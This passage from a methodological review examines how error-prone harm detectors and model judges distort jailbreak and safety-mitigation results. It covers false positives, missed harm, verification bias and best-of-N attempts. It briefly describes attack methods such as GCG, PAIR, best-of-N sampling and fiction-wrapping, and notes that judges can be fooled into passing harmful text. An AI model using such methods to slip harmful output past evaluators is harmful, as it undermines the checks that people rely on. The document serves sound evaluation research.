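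Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote may make the problem worse. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting pushes probabilities above one half towards 1 and those below one half towards 0, so the difference between the arms can grow. In the example where only the style changes, suppose that the detector's error rates apply independently to each reading of an output. A majority vote over three readings would raise sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 without the mitigation, but sensitivity with the mitigation would stay at 0.50. The false-positive rate would fall below 1% in both arms, and the apparent reduction in harm would grow from 30% to 43%.

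### A comparison that shrank when the labels were checked

Crayton studied whether pressure from a user makes a language model state facts about things that do not exist. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. In one condition, the user followed up with a neutral request to reconsider, while in another, the user insisted that the invented thing existed. The outcome was whether the model made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. Such a claim is not necessarily harmful, but the conditions are compared in the same way as in a test of a mitigation.

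A set of rules labelled the clear responses, and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labelled the ambiguous ones. Crayton checked this combined detector on 288 responses, with 48 from each condition and equal numbers from each model. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3. The detector agreed with 92% of them and had an F1 of 0.916. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score, with 1 as the best possible value.

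The results were much less uniform when Crayton separated the conditions.

| Condition | False positives | False-positive rate | Missed claims | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | 0 of 27 | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | 3 of 10 | −4.2 points |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | 0 of 23 | +2.1 points |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | 1 of 16 | +4.2 points |
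| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | 0 of 20 | +10.4 points |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | 0 of 28 | +2.1 points |

The tests did not establish that the false-positive rates differ between conditions. A test across all six conditions gave a p-value of 0.105, and the largest gap, between 33.3% and 2.6%, was not significant after correcting for the 15 pairwise comparisons. By Crayton's estimate, detecting a 10-point difference would require about 292 responses per condition that contain no unsupported claim. The audit had between 20 and 38.

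Crayton therefore tested the comparisons directly. He collected responses to four follow-up prompts for each of 300 combinations of a model and a question, and had both Mistral Large 3 and a second language model, MiniMax M3, label all 1,200 responses. The table shows the difference in unsupported claims for three pairs of prompts.

| Comparison | Detector | Mistral Large 3 (95% interval) | MiniMax M3 |
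|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, against neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Also insisting that the thing exists and asking for no hedging, against neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| The same insistent prompt, against an instruction to assume that it exists and answer directly | −16.3 points | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

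In the first comparison, the effect fell from 9.3 to 2.3 points, and the new interval includes zero. The detector had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Equal errors in both arms shrink a difference on average, so this overstatement is evidence that the detector erred differently on the two prompts, at least when judged against Mistral Large 3. The first audit could not have found this because it did not include the prompt that only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The effects in the other two comparisons kept their direction, and the detector's estimate for the third comparison was almost exactly right.

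The reference labels are uncertain too. The two language models disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 responses, and changing seven labels could remove the remaining effect of 2.3 points. Both models could also make the same mistakes, and comparing their labels would not expose those mistakes. Crayton collected no human labels and acknowledges that every result depends on the reference model.

He also tried to correct the second comparison using each condition's own sensitivity and specificity from the first audit. This reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The corrected value is closer to the reference result of 7.0, but the interval includes zero, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain. Correcting each arm separately is sensible, but 48 checked responses per arm were far too few for a precise estimate.

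A smaller test in the same paper gives stronger evidence of unequal sensitivity. Crayton built another judge to detect when models accept a false claim during a conversation. It found 65 of the 183 acceptances in the reference labels (36%) with neutral prompts, and 170 of 246 (69%) with prompts that asserted the claim. Each condition had 300 judgements, so the acceptance rates in the reference labels differed by 21 points. The difference based on the judge's labels would have been at least 28 points, even if all 21 of its false positives had occurred with neutral prompts. However, the two reference models agreed less well on this task, and Crayton uses the result only to illustrate the problem.

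### What has to be validated

Evaluators need to validate the comparison they intend to report by checking the detector in each arm, because a pooled score such as accuracy or F1 cannot show whether its errors differ between the arms. Crayton recommends checking both arms' outputs for the same requests and calculating the measured difference, the reference difference and an interval for the gap between them. That gap estimates b0 − b1 directly. The people or models that supply the reference labels should not see the detector's labels or know which result the researchers expect.

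Smaller errors take more checks to find. In the example where only the style changes, the false reduction is 6 points. If the detector's errors on the two outputs for each request are independent, people would need to check both outputs for about 470 requests to have an 80% chance of finding it, which would take about 31 hours at two minutes per output. When specificity falls to 0.85 and the measured reduction is 13.6 points too small, about 90 requests would be enough.

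Errors may still differ between the arms when a check finds no significant gap, so evaluators should compare the whole confidence interval for the gap with the effect they want to report. An error of up to 5 points could account for most of a measured reduction of 6 points, but for no more than an eighth of a reduction of 40 points. Evaluators should also publish the counts of correct flags, false positives, missed cases and correctly unflagged outputs in each arm, because readers need them to judge both relative and absolute reductions. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend reporting judge performance separately for each model and attack.

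The checked outputs must be a representative sample of the evaluation's outputs. Crayton also audited 550 responses chosen to include many difficult cases, and the same detector's F1 on them was only 0.669. Such a sample helps show how a detector fails, but its error rates do not apply to the full set of outputs. Evaluators also have to repeat the check when they change the detector, the requests or the mitigation, because error rates measured for one model may not hold for another.

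Better labels cannot make two arms comparable if their prompts set different tasks. One of Crayton's prompts allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so a detailed description of an invented film could be a legitimate response to that prompt but an unsupported claim under another. He therefore refused to treat the difference between that prompt and the one that appealed to authority as an effect of pressure, even though there was also a 15-point difference in the reference labels.

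## How accurate are the detectors used in safety evaluations?

Published accuracy figures for the same detector vary widely. The HarmBench classifier, often used in research on attacks, agreed with people on 93% of outputs when its developers tested it in 2024, but on only 45% of one group of outputs in a 2026 audit. The two tests used very different outputs, and a detector's error rates depend heavily on the outputs used to test it.

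### The first validation sets

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published 510 harmful requests in *HarmBench* and trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to classify the answers. An attack counted as successful if the tested model did what was requested or clearly tried to, so malicious code counted even if it was faulty. The classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set of about 600 outputs.

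In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a detector to measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker. It gives refusals a score of 0 and other answers a score between 0 and 1, based on how specific and convincing they are. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses from four models, produced with 17 jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training. On average, the detector's scores were 0.012 higher than the labellers' scores, while those from phrase matching were 0.484 higher. Some of the detector's errors cancelled out in that average, though. On responses the labellers had scored above 0, it was off by about 0.2 on average.

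Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier. Souly and colleagues explain that jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing often make it less capable too, so its answers contain no refusal but little useful information.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six detectors on 300 outputs, of which 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 were harmless examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak outputs and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. In total, 110 outputs were harmful and 190 harmless. The last two columns of the table apply each detector's error rates to the running example, where the true reduction is 16 points, or 80%.

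| Detector | Agreement | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 90.7% | 0.95 | 11.6% | 13.3 points | 47% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 90.3% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 12.9 points | 49% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 0.89 | 13.2% | 12.1 points | 43% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 0.87 | 26.8% | 9.7 points | 25% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 0.39 | 9.0% | 4.8 points | 32% |
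| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 0.91 | 64.2% | 4.3 points | 6% |

Even the two detectors with more than 90% agreement would make an 80% reduction look like less than 50%. But their false-positive rates are probably higher here than they would be in an evaluation where most harmless outputs are plain refusals, because a third of the test set was chosen to be confusing.

### Tests of style and of general-purpose judges

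Eiras and colleagues ran the style test described earlier on 100 of the JailbreakBench outputs. Besides stories, they tried a news style and bullet points. With the news style, the share of harmful outputs that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 24%, half the increase that stories caused.

Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges but would still distort a comparison between the two styles. The HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate fell from 22% to 16%, while its sensitivity barely changed. If 20% of outputs were harmful in both styles, the classifier would flag 35% of outputs in the original style and 30% in bullet points. A mitigation that only made the model write in lists would therefore appear to cut harm by about 15% in relative terms, although this estimate rests on a difference of a few outputs.

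*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models on 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974, while the general-purpose models had sensitivities between 0.06 and 0.65. Gao's figures imply that people labelled 270 of the outputs harmful, so we can calculate the harm rate each detector would report.

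| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Measured rate (true rate 45%) | Relative reduction in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 16% | 53% | 40% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.9% | 8% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.6% | 3% | 51% |

The same outputs could therefore produce a published attack success rate of 53% or 3%. Qwen2.5-7B gives the best relative reduction even though it misses 83% of the harm, because it wrongly flagged only 3 of 326 harmless outputs. That count is too small to rely on, and the model's true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%, which would lower the relative reduction to about 42%. Either way, the absolute reduction would be less than 3 points.

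Gao concludes that classifiers flag too much and general-purpose judges miss too much. The two Qwen models fit this pattern, but Phi-3.5-mini had lower sensitivity and slightly lower precision than the classifier. Gao ran compressed versions of the models and didn't tune the judges' instructions, so the results are weak evidence about larger judges. Gao, like Eiras and colleagues, found that someone trying to fool a judge can often get harmful text past it.

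### High agreement can hide missed harm

Most outputs in an evaluation may be easy to label. Wan and colleagues applied eight detectors to their 1,040 hand-labelled outputs from attacks on two Llama models. Of these outputs, 48 were harmful. All eight detectors left the same 918 outputs unflagged. They disagreed on 112 others, which included 39 of the 48 harmful outputs.

| Detector | Harmful outputs missed (of 48) | Sensitivity | Harmless outputs flagged (of 992) | False-positive rate | Agreement |
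|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 0.81 | 8 | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 0.79 | 12 | 1.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 20 | 2.0% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 7 | 0.85 | 24 | 2.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 16 | 0.67 | 16 | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Phrase matching | 7 | 0.85 | 27 | 2.7% | 96.7% |
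| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 0.27 | 45 | 4.5% | 92.3% |

The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labelers on 97.4% of outputs but missed almost half of the outputs they had labeled harmful. A detector that flagged nothing would have agreed with them on 95.4%, which is more than OpenAI's moderation tool did.

The false-positive rates are much lower than in the JailbreakBench comparison, probably because most of the harmless outputs were easy to classify. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals and 20% of borderline harmless answers. Its overall false-positive rate is about 2% if one harmless output in ten is borderline, and about 10% if half are. A mitigation that replaces borderline answers with refusals would therefore lower the false-positive rate without any change in the detector.

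Published error rates can also contain mistakes. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) chose a Llama 2 classifier that reportedly agreed with people on 88 of 100 outputs, despite missing 47% of the harmful ones. The figures for three other detectors in the same comparison imply that about 43 of the 100 outputs were harmful. If so, the Llama 2 classifier's error rates would give an agreement of only about 76%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

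### An audit with near-chance accuracy

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which Schwinn and colleagues claim that language-model judges are on average only slightly better than a coin flip at recognising successful attacks. They randomly chose 100 HarmBench requests and tested four open models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. They used five attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, several times.
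- GCG adds a computed string of characters to the request.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations and keeps the output that a judge scores as most harmful.

The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored every output, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs and hired labellers did another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, the number quoted earlier, but that appears to be a misprint.) Labels ran from 1 to 5, and an output counted as harmful if its label was 3 or higher. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them on whether the output was harmful in 95% of cases.

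The paper reports that 1,437 outputs (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless. The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total and the paper says low harm scores were more common than high ones. If so, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were correct. The sample combines different numbers of outputs from each attack and model, so this figure isn't StrongREJECT's precision in any particular evaluation.

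Schwinn and colleagues then tested Aegis Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3 on 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% accurate on the larger Gemma model's.

A different threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

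Combining the judges did not solve the problem either. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found that when three judges mislabelled an output, the fourth usually did too. On such outputs, three of the four judges had an accuracy of 30% or less. If the judges' mistakes were independent, their accuracy would have stayed close to its overall level of more than 50%. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

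As a partial remedy, Schwinn and colleagues recommend using the 41 requests on which the judges did best, where average accuracy was 70%. This figure is probably optimistic because they chose the requests using the same labels. Leaving out the other requests could also remove the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

The errors also changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Many of best-of-N's apparent successes were harmless outputs that the judge had flagged as harmful.

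### How labelling only flagged outputs biases the results

Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged outputs because most attacks fail, so people labelling every output would have spent most of their time confirming refusals. But this choice biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. It arises, for example, when only patients who test positive have the examination that gives a definite diagnosis.

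In the running example without the mitigation, the detector flags 1,600 harmful and 400 harmless outputs. If people labelled only those 2,000, the detector would appear to have caught every harmful output and flagged every harmless one, so its measured sensitivity would be 1 instead of 0.80 and its measured specificity 0 instead of 0.95.

Schwinn and colleagues avoided this extreme by testing judges other than the one that selected the outputs, but a milder form of the bias remains if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a second detector could also have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flag most of the harmless outputs that the first one wrongly flagged.

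| Outputs without the mitigation | Number | Flagged by the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the first | 1,600 | 1,440 (90%) |
| Harmless, flagged by the first | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Harmful, not flagged by the first | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Harmless, not flagged by the first | 7,600 | 80 (1%) |
| All harmful | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) |
| All harmless | 8,000 | 400 (5%) |

On a balanced sample of outputs flagged by the first detector, the second would correctly label 90% of the harmful outputs and 20% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 55%. On a balanced sample of all outputs, its accuracy would be 87.5%. A good detector can therefore appear little better than chance when it is audited only on outputs that another detector flagged.

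The near-chance result applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT has already flagged, where the other judges can hardly tell correct flags from incorrect ones. *GuidedBench* (2025) drew 700 outputs at random from about 32,000, and three language-model judges agreed with two human experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of them. The two experts agreed with each other on 93.4%. Many of those outputs may have been easy to label, but judges don't necessarily fail when refusals are removed. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), StrongREJECT still had an accuracy of 93% on one test set without refusals.

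The finding still matters for attacks such as best-of-N, which generate thousands of outputs and count as successful if the judge flags one. Schwinn and colleagues show that many of these flags are wrong.

Their audit cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it did not flag. The corrected ranking of attacks is therefore reliable only if sensitivity is similar for all of them, as with any precision correction. Suppose a judge flags 50% of one attack's outputs with a precision of 60%, and 40% of another's with a precision of 90%. The corrected rates are 30% and 36%, so the second attack looks stronger. But if the judge flags 60% of the harmful outputs from the first attack and 95% of those from the second, the true rates are 50% and 38%, and the first attack is stronger.

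The judges' measured accuracy also depends on how harm is defined. Outputs labeled 3 counted as harmful, although the model had only partially complied, giving some relevant information with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. A judge that calls only full answers harmful would be marked wrong on these outputs even if it applied its own definition perfectly. This could account for some of the judges' apparent misses, but not for StrongREJECT's many false positives, because a narrower human definition would have made even more of its flags wrong.

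### Errors by model, attack and topic

The table collects results for the HarmBench classifier from the studies described above.

| Labelled outputs | Share harmful | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (596 outputs) | 45% | 0.97 | 16% | 90% |
| JailbreakBench comparison (300) | 37% | 0.87 | 27% | 78% |
| Balanced JailbreakBench subset (100) | 50% | 0.88 | 22% | 83% |
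| The same 100, rewritten as stories | 50% | 0.64 | 14% | 75% |
| Attacks on Llama 2 (520) | 4% | 0.77 | 1.2% | 98% |
| Attacks on Llama 3 (520) | 5% | 0.38 | 0% | 97% |

The last two rows come from Wan and colleagues, who used the same requests and the same type of attack on both models. The classifier missed 5 of 22 harmful outputs from Llama 2 and 16 of 26 from Llama 3. It flagged 23 outputs from Llama 2 and 10 from Llama 3, which looks like a 57% reduction in harm, although people found slightly more harmful outputs from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the opposite direction, flagging more than twice as many outputs from Llama 3 as from Llama 2. Phrase matching identified 32 of the tool's 34 false positives on Llama 3 as refusals, most of them to requests about bombs or other weapons.

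Topic explains many of the missed outputs. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 outputs from Llama 3, and 14 of them were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 outputs, and 23 of them were misinformation. With either detector, a mitigation that worked well on weapons but poorly on misinformation would look more effective than it was.

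A detector's accuracy also depends on the type of attack. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that GPT-4o missed none of the harmful outputs from automated attacks but had many false positives, often because it counted partial answers as harmful. It did miss some harmful outputs when people attacked the models over several turns. Relying on GPT-4o alone would therefore have made the human attackers look less effective, compared with the automated attacks, than they really were.

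### Current judges and models with defences

Most of the judges in these audits are old, and newer ones do not necessarily agree with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two recent safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The success rates they measured differed by about 30% on two of the models tested.

In some checks, newer general-purpose judges have agreed closely with people. *RedDarwin* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a judge, and it agreed with two human annotators on 95 and 96 of 100 outputs. The judge counted 47 successes, while the annotators counted 42 and 45, respectively. These figures imply that it raised five false alarms and missed no successes when measured against the first annotator, and raised three and missed one against the second. Its false-positive rate was therefore between 5% and 9%. Errors at these rates would make the 80% reduction in the running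 example appear as 54% to 62%.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) validated three judges on 300 conversations. The best was GPT-OSS-20B, with an F1 of 86%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3 8B. The paper estimates that GPT-OSS-20B wrongly flags about 12% of harmless conversations and misses about 15% of harmful ones, and it gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points for the attack success rate. But with these error rates, the measured rate is within that margin of the true rate only if between about 35% and 54% of attacks succeed. If 4% succeeded, the measured rate would be about 15%.

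*TRAP* (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, acting as judges, with labels from three people. The people did not see the judges' verdicts and used the same definition of success that the judges received, so disagreements between the people and the judges are less likely to come from different definitions.

Few studies check whether a defence changes the detector's errors. Schwinn and colleagues tested no defences, but warn that one, Circuit Breakers, may cause more judge errors because it trains models to respond to unsafe requests with meaningless text. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) covered attacks with and without defences, and the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 82% in one setting and 90% in the other. A gap this large could distort the measured effect of a defence, but accuracy alone doesn't show by how much.

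*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked Llama Guard 3 on 97 outputs from models with and without a defence. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged five and missed none, so the paper calls its estimates of the defence's effect conservative. They are conservative if false positives are about as common with the defence as without it. But if all five came from undefended models, these errors would have made the defence look more effective than it was.

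Sensitivity is hardest to measure on the best-defended models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a set of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 attack attempts and found 89% agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely produced harmful outputs, so the researchers audited a separate random sample of 100 outputs from each. If 2% of a model's outputs were harmful, that sample would contain about two harmful outputs, and people would have to label about 5,000 outputs to find 100 harmful ones.

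## What changes when one success in many attempts counts?

Many attack tests make N attempts at each harmful request and count the attack as successful if the detector flags any output. This makes sense if one harmful answer is all an attacker needs, but it also gives the detector N chances to raise a false alarm. The best-of-N attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* produced so many false alarms for this reason.

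### False alarms over many attempts

Suppose that none of the N outputs is harmful. The detector leaves each one unflagged with probability 1 − f, so if its errors are independent, it leaves all of them unflagged with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The false-positive rate per goal is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| False-positive rate per output | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
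| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

A mitigation that stopped all harm would still have these measured rates. With the detector from the running example and ten attempts per request, 40% of goals would appear to have been reached.

To keep the rate per goal at 5%, f has to be about 0.05 / N. For an attack with 10,000 attempts, that is one false alarm in about 200,000 harmless outputs. By the rule of three, to show that a detector is this specific, people would have to confirm that about 600,000 outputs are harmless, and the detector would have to flag none of them.

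Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much detectors' results can differ when N is large. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. With one output per request, the measured success rate was 0% with phrase matching, a trained classifier and a language-model judge. With 100 outputs per request, it was 100% with phrase matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the judge. An informal manual check put the rate at about 42%.

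If 42% is right and the judge missed none of those goals, then the judge wrongly counted 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points as successes. A false-positive rate of about 0.15% per output would be enough to cause this. The estimate is rough because the manual check had no formal criteria.

### Why missed harm matters less

A detector that misses one harmful output may still catch another for the same goal. If h of the N outputs are harmful, the probability that the detector flags at least one output is

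1 − (1 − Se)ʰ·(1 − f)ᴺ⁻ʰ

With the running example's detector and ten outputs, this is 87% if one output is harmful and 97% if two are. Some of the increase comes from false alarms on harmless outputs, which happen to give the right answer for the goal as a whole.

The next table compares one attempt per request with ten. It assumes that attempts are independent and that, for every request, each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a harmful output without the mitigation and a 4% chance with it.

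| Detector | Absolute reduction, N = 1 | Absolute reduction, N = 10 | Relative reduction, N = 1 | Relative reduction, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 16 points | 55.7 points | 80% | 62% |
| Missed harm only | 12.8 points | 54.7 points | 80% | 66% |
| False alarms only | 15.2 points | 33.4 points | 63% | 36% |
| Both | 12 points | 32.7 points | 60% | 37% |

With one attempt, missed harm lowers the absolute reduction more than false alarms do, as shown earlier. With ten attempts, false alarms lower it by 22 points and missed harm by only 1.

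Even if the detector's error rates per output are the same with and without the mitigation, its error rates per goal also differ. Without the mitigation, a goal that the attack reaches has 2.2 harmful outputs on average, so the detector flags 95% of such goals. With the mitigation, the average is 1.2, and the detector flags 89%. The measured reduction is therefore not the true reduction multiplied by one constant, so the simple corrections for equal errors do not apply to rates per goal.

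### When false alarms cluster

The formula for independent errors usually overstates the false-positive rate per goal, because some requests cause many more false alarms than others. If f differs between requests, the rate per goal is the average of 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ over the requests, which is always lower than the rate would be if every request had the average f.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags half of the harmless outputs for one request in ten and never errs on the other requests. Its average false-positive rate is still 5%, but the rate per goal grows much more slowly as attempts increase and never exceeds 10%.

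| Attempts per request | Same f for every request | False alarms on one request in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

The rate stops growing only if the detector never errs on the other requests. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the outputs for those requests, the rate per goal would reach about 19% at 100 attempts and almost 100% at 10,000. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied widely between requests, so some clustering is likely. Evaluators can't measure this clustering from an average false-positive rate, so they need to check several harmless outputs for each request.

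True successes also cluster on some requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each request's chance of success with a beta distribution, a curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. It estimates the curve from a few attempts per request and uses it to predict the success rate with more attempts. If a detector labels those first attempts, the prediction will include the detector's false alarms.

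### Selecting the detector's mistakes

Some tests keep only the output that the detector scores as most harmful. Each score depends on both the output's harmfulness and the detector's error on that output, so the highest of many scores tends to include a large upward error.

Suppose every output is harmless, the detector's scores follow a normal distribution, and 5% of them exceed the threshold, which puts the threshold 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. On average, the highest of 10 scores is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. With enough attempts, a harmless output can score well above the threshold and look like a clear success.

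A flag is also more likely to be false if it comes after many failed attempts. False alarms make up a share f·(1 − p) / m of all flags. If f is 1%, roughly a tenth of flags are false for a request that produces about one flag in every 10 attempts, and about half are false for a request that produces one in every 50. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked solutions to mathematical problems that an automatic verifier had accepted, and the share of wrong solutions was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated how often the verifier was wrong.

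*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that correct answers kept appearing as a model generated more answers to each problem, but choosing the answer with the highest score stopped improving results before 100 samples.

A second detector for the final verdict helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the running example with ten attempts and no harm, the first detector would flag a false success for 40% of goals. A second detector with independent errors and the same false-positive rate would accept 5% of those, leaving false successes for 2% of goals. Many more would remain if the two detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

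### Different numbers of attempts measure different things

A best-of-N rate is not comparable with a single-attempt rate, even with a perfect detector. In the running example, the same mitigation prevents 80% of harmful outputs but only 62% of successful ten-attempt attacks. Both figures are correct, because the first counts individual outputs and the second counts attacks in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeds.

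Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that had mixed single-attempt and many-attempt success rates. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the original study reported a success rate of 0.89 for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged but varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The researchers generated eight outputs with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. One model then chose the highest-scoring output, and another judged it. GCG adds a string to the request and searched for that string for 500 steps, but the researchers then generated and judged only one output.

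If every request had the same chance of success and attempts were independent, a chance of about 0.6% per output would produce a best-of-392 success rate of 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

They also repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 outputs for each setting. The success rate for a single output stayed at about 0.2 with most settings, lower than GCG's 0.31. GCG may therefore have been the stronger attack per attempt, although the two figures come from different experiments.

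The best-of-49 rate, by contrast, rose with temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. A higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. If half the requests succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do, the single-attempt rate is 20% and the best-of-49 rate is about 50%. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

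In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. The success rate was 0.83. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but had tried each unchanged request only once. Its best jailbreak reached 0.88 on this model, while most stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so their rates are not directly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

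Chouldechova and colleagues assumed a perfect judge for this part of their argument. In practice, some of the 0.83 may be false alarms, especially since very high temperatures can produce incoherent text. Such errors would not weaken their point that attacks should be compared with a baseline given the same number of attempts.

### Remedies and their costs

Both arms should get the same number of attempts per request (N). Suppose a detector with a 1% false-positive rate checks 50 outputs per request in one arm and 10 in the other. Even if no output is harmful, the detector will flag at least one output for about 39% of requests in the first arm and about 10% in the second. The arms' signed errors therefore differ, even though the detector's false-positive rate per output is the same in both. Using the same N removes this false difference but doesn't remove the false alarms.

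Attacks allowed the same number of attempts can still need different amounts of computation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because some use extra models or long searches to write each prompt. In one of their tests, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story. The rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one attempt. When each could produce at most five outputs, DeepInception's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. This limit also left the rewriting attack with only one search, so the number of outputs may not explain the whole reversal.

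Evaluators can report the share of all outputs that the detector flags, which keeps false alarms from accumulating across attempts. But this rate does not show how often a persistent attacker would succeed, and it is hard to interpret for attacks that use earlier outputs to choose the next prompt. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which shows both the single-attempt rate and how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts.

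**Stricter criteria and human checks.** Evaluators can also change what counts as a success. The table applies several rules to the running example with ten attempts per request, under the same assumptions as before.

| Rule for counting a goal as reached | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one output is truly harmful | 89% | 34% | 56 points | 62% |
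| Detector flags one output | 89% | 57% | 33 points | 37% |
| Detector flags two outputs | 62% | 19% | 44 points | 70% |
| Detector flags the same output twice | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 67% |
| People confirm the first flagged output | 71% | 23% | 49 points | 68% |
| People confirm any flagged output | 83% | 28% | 55 points | 66% |

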